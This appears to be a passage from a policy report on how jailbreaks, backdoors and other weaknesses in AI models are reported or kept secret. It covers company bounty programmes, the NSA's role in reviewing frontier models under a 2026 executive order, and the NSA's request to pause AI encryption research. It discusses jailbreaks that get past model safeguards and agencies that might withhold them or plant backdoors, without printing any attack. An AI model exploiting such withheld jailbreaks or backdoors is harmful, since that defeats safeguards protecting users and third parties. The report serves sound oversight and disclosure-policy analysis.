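When an agency or a researcher decides to report a weakness, the company may have no one ready to receive it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public channel for reporting any kind of flaw, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Only 8 per cent of the companies that supply the models had no channel, compared with 68 per cent of data science platforms. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has patched AI flaws that its policy never mentioned, so leaving AI out of a policy is not always a refusal to fix AI flaws.

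Companies that did mention AI were selective about which reports they would accept. Six of the seven policies that covered poisoned training data accepted reports of it, but only three of the 11 that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of those.

The companies gave different reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar problems. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may not be feasible. OpenAI said that such problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta said that some cannot be reproduced consistently. Seven companies regarded the behaviour as normal for the product, and eight wanted evidence of real impact. Google (2023) also excluded harm that people could already do with other tools.

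Google's point about sessions is fair when a user gets a chatbot to tell a rude joke, but weak when the answer helps the user attack someone else, because the victim was never in the session. OpenAI's point is technically sound and agrees with what Lohn and Hoffman predicted. It does not justify turning reports away, though, because a developer can hardly train a filter against a technique it has not heard about.

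These policies have only partly changed since the study. Google's reward programme of October 2025 pays up to $20,000 for attacks that alter a victim's account or data but still excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through a feature in the product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feature and found that it gave them no way to describe a jailbreak method and did not confirm that anyone had received the report. Earlier, in October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed Elon Musk's xAI about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

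Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that among the leading developers only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report jailbreaks. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its general safety programme, but runs a private one for universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and has doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants in the companies' private programmes have to sign non-disclosure agreements, which at Anthropic cover even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The companies also grade the severity of each report by criteria that the finder cannot see. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but anyone can use it without such an agreement and can tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in the field and would benefit from better terms, but the restrictions they object to are in the companies' own rules.

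*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) says that many researchers do not report flaws at all, or tell only one developer when several are affected. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute welcomed reward programmes in 2025, but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. Transluce, an independent tester, sorts weaknesses under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. It gives developers advance warning of universal jailbreaks and other severe weaknesses that have a feasible fix, and puts most other problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category.

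The industry is also trying to agree on how to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale rates them from 0 to 4, based on how much ability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that will take a long time to fix can get a higher rating. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a rating system with much the same criteria (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

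An intelligence agency can contact an AI developer directly, so it doesn't need a public reporting form. But poor reporting channels give the agency more reason to keep a jailbreak secret, because it can expect the jailbreak to work for longer if outsiders who find the same one can't reach the developer. Non-disclosure agreements can also stop researchers from warning the government, which leaves the agency's defensive staff dependent on what the developer passes on. Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

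### Assumptions of the VEP that fail

The VEP is based on the assumptions that a flaw is a mistake in a product, that the product's maker can fix it once told, and that until then the danger comes from attackers.

A jailbreak might not qualify for review, because the charter excludes the misuse of a device's intended features, and some companies describe jailbreaks in similar terms. The charter also excludes flaws that the maker knows about. That makes sense for software, because the maker can patch a known flaw. But an AI developer might know about a jailbreak for months without being able to block it fully, and an agency could keep using it throughout that time without a review. If a jailbreak did reach the board, a decision to tell one developer might leave several other models exposed. A yearly review would also be too slow for safeguards that can change within weeks.

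A backdoor that someone else planted fits the process better, because it is a specific secret and warning users helps them. But the process assumes that a patch will follow, and users may have to abandon the model instead. If the agency planted the backdoor itself, the process may not apply, because the charter covers flaws that the government discovers.

Evaluation gaps fit the board's process worst. The board considers how likely others are to find a flaw and what damage they could do with it, but a gap can hurt people even if nobody exploits it. The faulty test may belong to a government or an outside evaluator, in which case the model's maker is the wrong party to notify. The hospitals and ministries that trusted the test need the warning most. The charter lets the board advise selected organisations on how to protect themselves, but for an evaluation gap that may mean telling them to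 stop using the model.

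## How the NSA came to hold both roles for AI in the United States

In 2026 the NSA's director gained the power to decide which American AI models are good enough at hacking to need early government review. That year, the agency reportedly used one such model to test American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in foreign ones. A civilian body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models, but it has less power and no spying mission.

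### Before the executive order

The NSA set up its AI Security Center in September 2023, as part of the agency's defensive side, to help protect AI systems that matter to national security. In October 2024 a memorandum from President Biden assigned unclassified and classified testing of AI models to different agencies. The AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, would be AI companies' main contact and run unclassified tests. The NSA, through its center, would run classified tests of how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in 2025.

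That administration also scrapped AI security reviews that it called overly burdensome. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the administration began to rethink this approach after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 2, on defence, directs agencies to strengthen military, intelligence and civilian systems, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse for software flaws, which became Gold Eagle.

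Clause 3(a) tells the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, to develop a classified set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, Defense Department officials and CISA, but the order gives none of them a vote. On the board that reviews software flaws, other departments can outvote the Defense Department, which contains the NSA.

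Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure important systems. NSA staff could therefore study a model for a month before a bank or a software maker can use it to find flaws in its own code.

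The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not spell them out. The limits on use could determine whether the NSA may use a model it is testing to look for flaws in a foreign ministry's software, and whether it may keep the flaws it finds.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. This is narrower than a ban on government interference because it leaves powers under other laws untouched, including export controls, which the government used ten days later.

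The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also described a second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum tells security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, and directs the NSA, through the AI Security Center, to work with companies to protect data centres and AI technology. Within a week, the NSA had been told to judge powerful models, help secure them and adopt them.

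### A framework the public cannot read

The government finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and presented it to selected companies on 4 August. Those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

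Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, is suing for the text. Its court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), cites press reports that the government would hold a model in a high-security environment for the 30 days, log everyone's access to it and restrict access by the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model.

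The framework appears to be unclassified, so the White House is withholding it by choice. The identities of the "trusted partners" are also secret, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they might include foreign governments. Some companies that were not briefed may stay out because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

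Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, objected in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to Congress's audit office. Even the VEP has to produce a yearly public appendix, though the only one released had little detail.

### What happens to a weakness found in testing

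If NSA testers find a jailbreak in an unreleased model, the order does not require them to tell the developer or forbid them to use the jailbreak, and it does not assign the decision to anyone else. Clause 3(a) comes closest to a disclosure rule. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but those assessments cover how well a model hacks. A developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold without learning how the testers got past its safeguards.

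The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes the review as "enabling timely repair of any flaws detected". The officials may well have intended this, and the order's stated purpose of improving security supports that reading, but the order's text does not require such repair.

Later documents have not publicly filled the gap. The Congressional Research Service said the June memorandum's work with industry could include information sharing and joint testing, but that is not a promise to disclose every weakness. The August framework might contain a rule, but CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reported that the White House had not disclosed its reporting procedures or what would happen if a model showed dangerous abilities. The nondisclosure terms could even make matters worse, because testers bound to protect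 one company's secrets might not be free to warn a rival whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

A model under test may also find flaws in other people's software. As with flaws that companies report to the clearinghouse, the VEP's board might never review these flaws if the terms of access count as a partner agreement. No public document settles whether they do.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse has a defensive purpose. Under the order, it coordinates scanning so that organisations do not search the same code, checks that reported flaws are real, and helps get patches written and distributed. The Treasury leads it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, describes it as a joint operation of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments. According to FDD's *The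 AI Cyber Fix Washington Can’t Afford To Botch* (2026), companies may share newly discovered software flaws and information about how their models behave.

Nobody has published how much of this information reaches the NSA, or whether its signals intelligence staff may see it. The order does not forbid the agency to use the reports for spying. Experts worried that reports made under the EU's reporting law could be used this way, and China's system shows that reports made for defence can end up with a spy service. Unlike those systems, Gold Eagle is voluntary, so a company that distrusts it can stop reporting. The Treasury also has no obvious interest in leaving flaws unfixed in the software that banks use.

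Most of the published doubts are about whether the programme will work. FDD warned that the government has too few people who understand both AI and security, and that a central store of unpatched flaws will be a valuable target for hackers. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the programme in the 2027 budget. Protect Democracy says Geller raised questions about the Treasury's oversight and the funding of the programme's central technology system.

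The legal basis is also uncertain. Companies share information partly because a 2015 law protects them from some of the legal consequences, but that law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official said that without it "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed a stopgap that would extend the law only until 11 December. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* criticised the effort for having no built-in way to exchange information with allies, who run much of the same software.

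### Mythos and the NSA

The NSA was using Mythos before the order existed. In February the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, moved to cut off Anthropic after the company refused to relax its limits on certain military uses of its models. The department also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Axios's *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) cites two sources who said the NSA was still using Mythos Preview in April.

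In June, Senator Mark Warner said he had learned from Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, that Mythos needed only hours to get into nearly all of the government's classified systems. A US official later said Warner had misunderstood. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the work was red-teaming, in which authorised testers attack a system to find its weak points. The official also said the agency's red teams had the right to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders.

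The clearest evidence that the NSA uses one model for both missions came in August. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating its ability to find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Such an evaluation does not show that the agency has used the model to break into those networks. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) relayed the report and added that the NSA had obtained special exceptions from Anthropic. The terms of those exceptions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work on foreign networks relied on access that Anthropic had granted for defence.

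Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, told a conference that month that "we want access to all the models". He said humans would always check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. He did not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model. Seeking this access creates a further conflict of interest, because the agency's director judges the same companies' products. A developer hoping for a quick and lenient review has a reason to offer the NSA generous access, and the NSA has a reason to favour developers that do so.

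### The June restrictions

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. According to Protect Democracy, the government had never before used export controls to control access to a model. It later let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and lifted all restrictions on 30 June.

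The jailbreak that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 helped bring this about. The law firm Paul, Weiss cited news reports that federal officials had also found a way past some of the safeguards. The government did not keep this weakness to itself, and Anthropic was able to block it. But Amazon already knew about the jailbreak, so the government could not have counted on keeping it secret. The case does not show what would have happened if only the NSA had found it.

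The restrictions also hurt the NSA. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5, and its red teams could no longer use Mythos to test classified networks, so the NSA probably did not arrange the episode to get the model for itself. Dozens of security experts objected that the government was weakening defence in general. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) that the government had set a precedent against American models doing "defensive security research".

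Later that month, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The request was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government took a competitor's models offline in an afternoon. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The models went on general release in July.

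### Reported reviews of unreleased models

On 6 December, Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than it has disclosed and occasionally slows them down. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The report appeared amid news that the administration had asked AI companies to pause some encryption research.

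VandeHei did not name the models, date the decisions or explain how the NSA slowed a release. Some of the models may be the ones the government openly restricted in June. But if the rest of the account is right, the voluntary scheme has in practice become close to the approval process that clause 3(c) disclaims. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already called it a "de facto licensing regime" in August.

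Slowing a dangerous model can improve security, and VandeHei thought the government's approach looked smart. But during an extra month of review, the NSA may have a capability that nobody else outside the company has. A developer asked to wait cannot easily tell whether the agency needs the time to reduce a danger or to use the model.

### CAISI's role and independence

CAISI has no part in foreign intelligence, so it gains nothing from leaving a weakness unfixed. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that CAISI's work with Anthropic revealed ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed. The executive order does not guarantee that such weaknesses will be fixed.

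CAISI is less independent of politics. It is part of the Commerce Department, as is the office that ordered the June restrictions. Hickok cited news that the administration had asked CAISI, only days after the order, to stop publishing its assessments of models. The order does not name CAISI. It calls for consulting Commerce, through NIST, on the design of the benchmark and the framework, but does not list either among the officials the NSA's director must consult about a particular model.

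A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would formally establish CAISI and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The bill would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI. Until this or a similar law passes, an administration can easily shrink or redirect CAISI.

| Body | Work on AI | What it receives | Exploits foreign systems? |
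|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are covered, helps run the secret tests, advises companies on security | Early access to models that companies volunteer; an undisclosed share of Gold Eagle's reports | Yes |
| CAISI | Tests models under voluntary agreements | Models before and after release | No |
| CISA | Defends civilian networks, helps design the tests and framework | Consultation on covered models; Gold Eagle reports | No |
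| Gold Eagle | Coordinates the search for software flaws and their repair | Flaws and other technical information from companies | No, but the Defense Department helps run it |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Can restrict access to models through export controls | Not public | No |

### Does a secret benchmark repeat the mistakes of Dual EC?

With Dual EC, NIST relied on the NSA, which knew more than NIST did and would not explain where the algorithm's constants came from. Some of those conditions have returned. The NSA's director applies a standard that he helped to set, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that outside experts cannot catch his errors. There is more secrecy than before in one respect, because outsiders cannot examine the benchmark at all, whereas Dual EC was public and Microsoft's cryptographers could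 spot the danger in it.

Classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, as Hickok accepted while criticizing the secrecy. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the benchmark.

A bad benchmark would do less direct damage than a bad encryption standard. Dual EC was built into products and probably made them vulnerable, but a benchmark does not change the model, and other people can run their own tests. A model below the threshold avoids an extra review, but the NSA does not certify it as safe.

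The agency could still abuse the benchmark by setting the threshold low to see more models early, or by leaving out of the tests a behaviour it hoped to exploit. An honest mistake could create the same gap. Jennifer Tang of the Institute for Security and Technology doubted that capability tests would catch failures that appear only when a model works with other systems and tools. With a public benchmark, other researchers could at least notice what was missing.

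The AI Security Center's advice to companies resembles Dual EC more than the benchmark does. If a developer builds the NSA's recommendations into its safeguards, they affect every customer. The developer would be in RSA's position, knowing that the advice came from the NSA but not which of the agency's missions it served. The advice could also be excellent, as the NSA's advice on the S-boxes in the Data Encryption Standard was.

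### Is the NSA the only agency able to do it?

The main argument for the NSA's role, which VandeHei makes, is that no other federal agency has both the skill and the staff to red-team the top models. Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, with some of the most advanced code-breaking and hacking tools in the world. To judge whether a model could break into a well-defended network, testers need to know how such break-ins work. They may also need to compare the model's methods with classified ones to tell whether it has found something new. Taking the NSA out of testing could reduce the conflict of interest but leave the government with a worse understanding of the danger.

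This is a good argument for involving the NSA, but a weaker one for letting its director make the final decision. CAISI has found weaknesses that a developer then repaired, and it has measured the hacking ability of a Chinese model. The Federation of American Scientists also points to federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities, technical staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. The NSA's lead in staff is partly due to the government having funded a large signals intelligence agency for over seventy years, while no law yet establishes its civilian AI testers.

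### Documented misuse and structural risk

No public evidence shows that the NSA has hidden a jailbreak from an AI developer in order to use it, planted a backdoor in an American model, rigged the benchmark, or used an unreleased model it received for testing to attack a foreign network. The reported work with Mythos is evidence of a dual role, which the June memorandum encourages, but not of misuse. Proving misuse would require showing, for example, that testers found a weakness and the agency exploited it while the developer and its customers did not know about it.

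The structural risk does not depend on such proof. The NSA can get early access to models, benefits from some of their weaknesses, and works under no published rule about which weaknesses it must report. Its staff could act in good faith and still delay reporting a jailbreak because it was useful, much as officials reportedly did with EternalBlue. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since the scheme is a few months old and most of its records are secret. Dual EC had been in NIST's standard for seven years before leaked documents gave outsiders strong reason to think the NSA had weakened it on purpose.

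## The NSA's request to pause AI research on encryption

In the autumn of 2026, according to several news reports, the NSA asked leading AI companies to stop using their models to search for weaknesses in encryption. The models had already found some, and the companies had told the government. The weaknesses were in mathematics that much of the internet relies on, not in the models, which did what their developers asked. But they still put the NSA's two missions in conflict.

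Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings did not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies have not named the affected methods. VandeHei reported that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

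To fix a weakness of this kind, everyone who relies on the affected method has to switch to another, not just patch one program. The NSA has warned that some devices may need new hardware. This makes the choice between secrecy and disclosure harder than it was for EternalBlue. Publishing the details at once could help attackers long before many organisations had finished switching, but without any warning, those organisations would have no reason to hurry.

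### From private reports to a public warning

The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so most of the chronology comes from reporters' anonymous sources. VandeHei described private talks, beginning in the summer, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) includes an account of the pauses that two sources gave Reuters.

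| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer | Companies privately tell the government about their progress | Unnamed sources for the timing; the companies confirm that they reported weaknesses |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| 30 November | The Information reports that OpenAI has recently paused work on possible breakthroughs | News report |
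| 2 December | The NSA publishes a warning and advice on changing encryption methods | Official |
| 3 December | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Unnamed sources |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue their joint statement | Official company statement |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA has proposed rules for future research | Unnamed sources |

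Faisal (2026) reports in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that, according to the New York Times' sources, the agency also asked the two companies to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. Reuters' sources said that all three companies had paused, but VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

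### What the NSA told the public

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It credited AI companies with disclosing discoveries that affected some encryption in use. In a second statement that day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". They also noted that President Trump had ordered a faster move in June, in Executive Order 14412.

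The advice was mainly for military and classified networks and their contractors, but others could learn from it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that it told operators to find and remove several encryption methods that the government had not approved for those networks, including some that many websites use. Eight large technology companies publicly supported the faster move. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" in an interview for Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

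The warning did not identify a broken encryption method, so people guessed. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though businesses should still change methods quickly. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who wrote that his company "were briefed on something" and could not yet share all the details. Some large companies therefore knew more than the customers who had to decide how fast to act.

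In one short statement on 3 December, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement left the main questions unanswered, because it named no affected methods and did not seem to address the private discoveries. He thinks NIST should speak for the government on this subject and that cryptographers should get briefings they can discuss. As he understands it, the experts who know the details have had to promise secrecy. Much of the field distrusts the NSA, but he found the agency had been the most useful source of technical information.

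### The proposed rules and the "first look"

The NSA has sent AI companies a set of proposed rules, according to Reuters' sources. Industry workers doing sensitive cryptography work would need US security clearances. Companies would have to limit their customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA is also considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking research. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

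Under Executive Order 14409, companies can volunteer to give the government early access to their models. If the NSA saw the models first, it would also get their discoveries, and its code-breakers could learn of a weakness in encryption before banks, foreign governments or NIST could respond. This head start is more useful with encryption than with most software flaws. A patch usually stops an agency from using the same flaw to break into a computer again, but changing an encryption method protects only messages sent afterwards. An agency that recorded earlier messages can still read them if it can exploit the weakness. The NSA warned in December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An American agency with early notice could do the same, and could choose what to record while its targets still trusted the old method.

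The other proposals could help keep a weakness secret longer. If commercial models refuse to look for weaknesses, fewer outsiders will rediscover one, and clearances would oblige more of the people who know about it to keep quiet. Both measures would protect hospitals and banks from criminals while they change their encryption, but they would also bring the weakness closer to NOBUS. An outsider could not tell from the rules alone which purpose they served.

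A first look can also help defence. The NSA employs many mathematicians who could judge how serious a finding is, and its defensive staff could start protecting military networks before the news spreads. A rule with that purpose would need a deadline for telling NIST and the companies that have to replace the weak method, and somebody outside the NSA to enforce that deadline. The reported proposals include neither a deadline nor outside enforcement.

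### How much the warning counts in the NSA's favour

The NSA did warn people to stop using the affected kind of encryption. If it had mainly wanted to exploit the new weaknesses, it would have had good reason to stay quiet, because foreign ministries could read the warning too. According to VandeHei, the warning came sooner than the companies expected, and all three saw the detailed advice as good news. The NSA acted within months of the first private talks, whereas it reportedly kept EternalBlue secret for more than five years.

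However, the agency did not control the secret it was giving up. At least three companies were working on the same mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI had independently found weaknesses. Their statement does not say whether they found the same ones, but the NSA could hardly assume that nobody else would. The choice would have been a better test of the agency's priorities if nobody outside it had known about the weaknesses.

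The timing is also hard to judge. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a public guide with an image dated 30 September, said that traditional encryption "protects networks from adversaries today" and presented quantum computers as the danger. The private talks had started by then, but the companies may not yet have found the weaknesses they later reported. The guide's reassurance could also have been accurate if nobody could exploit the weaknesses in practice.

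Soghoian asks whether the NSA knew of the vulnerabilities before the companies did. Only people with access to classified information can answer, and he offers no evidence that it did. The question is reasonable because the NSA was years ahead of academic researchers on the Data Encryption Standard. If the agency knew, it warned the public only after others had found the vulnerabilities too. If it did not, the warning is fairly good evidence that it put defense ahead of exploitation in this case. Neither possibility shows what it would do if the proposed rules let it see a discovery first.

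### The case for restricting the research

Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption, according to VandeHei. AI companies are largely responsible for their own security, and a stolen method would be useful against every organisation still using the affected encryption. The fear is plausible, since even the NSA failed to stop thieves from taking EternalBlue. That theft is also a reason not to collect every company's findings in one agency.

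A pause could also give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Few organisations have as much money or as many engineers. Until the slower ones catch up, someone has to keep each newly discovered attack secret.

On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work happened and "who sees what when". OpenAI had taken a somewhat different position a day earlier in its joint statement with Anthropic, which cited a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies still agreed to keep their methods secret, which is consistent with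 opposing limits on research itself. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

### The case against

The companies were citing Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, especially when defenders need time to respond, and she welcomes closer work between AI companies and security agencies. But she distinguishes this from slowing research. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it, so a pause removes some of the evidence that the replacements are safe. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument describes how the field has worked for decades.

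Work from earlier in the year supports her. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers. The attack affected no system in use, so people learned of the problem before they depended on the scheme. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted a cryptographer who said that, with the world choosing new algorithms anyway, there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking them. If the pause covers new methods as well as old ones, organisations will be rushing to adopt the new methods while some of the best tools for testing them go unused.

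Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause may have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. However, the general gap between models is weak evidence of the gap in any one branch of mathematics, and a Chinese company would also need to look for the same weaknesses to catch up.

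Clearances would also be a problem because American AI companies employ experts from many countries. The companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve important research for American staff. Reuters' other source said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and bar them from reading it. Those researchers could take their skills to a foreign competitor, which would weaken the control the rules are meant to provide.

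The arguments against a pause are stronger than those against temporary secrecy. Keeping the details of an attack private for a few months does defenders little harm if they know which systems to replace. If researchers stop looking for weaknesses, defenders may not learn of the next one until an adversary uses it.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Reuters judged that a clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government failed to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs. In 1993 the White House announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Few people wanted it. Export rules treated strong encryption like a weapon, so American companies often sold foreign customers versions with 40-bit keys. The 56-bit keys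 of the Data Encryption Standard have 65,536 times as many possible values. Foreign companies could sell stronger products, and the government dropped most of the limits in 2000.

Those controls mainly restricted tools that protect information, whereas the NSA's proposals would restrict the search for weaknesses in those tools. The proposed rules might be easier to enforce at first. Anyone could copy an encryption program in the 1990s, but only a few companies have the most capable AI models. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could use export controls to take some of these models offline within hours. Enforcement will get harder as foreign models improve.

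The older controls also did damage after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak export keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

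## Rules for disclosing or keeping weaknesses in AI models

The NSA's proposed rules for encryption research would at least specify who is told about a discovery first. The United States has published no comparable rule for weaknesses in AI models themselves. The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered in June is for "software vulnerabilities", according to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Researchers and companies have proposed ways to report weaknesses in models, but few considered that an agency might prefer to exploit them.

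### The choices between telling and keeping

A state that knows of a weakness in an AI model has at least five choices:

- It can tell the developer. American and British government researchers found unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while working with the companies, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.
- It can tell a closed group of developers, which makes sense if several companies' models share the weakness.
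- It can tell the public in outline, describing the danger and the remedy but not the method. The NSA's December warning about encryption took roughly this form.
- It can delay, either to use the weakness for a limited time or to let someone prepare a fix.
- It can retain the weakness with no date for disclosing it, as the NSA reportedly did with EternalBlue.

A state can also combine these options, for example by telling the developer today and the public next month. Telling more people lets more of them protect themselves, but it also makes it more likely that an attacker finds out. An AI developer may never have a complete fix, so the state may have to decide how much to disclose while the weakness can still be exploited.

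### Proposals for reporting weaknesses

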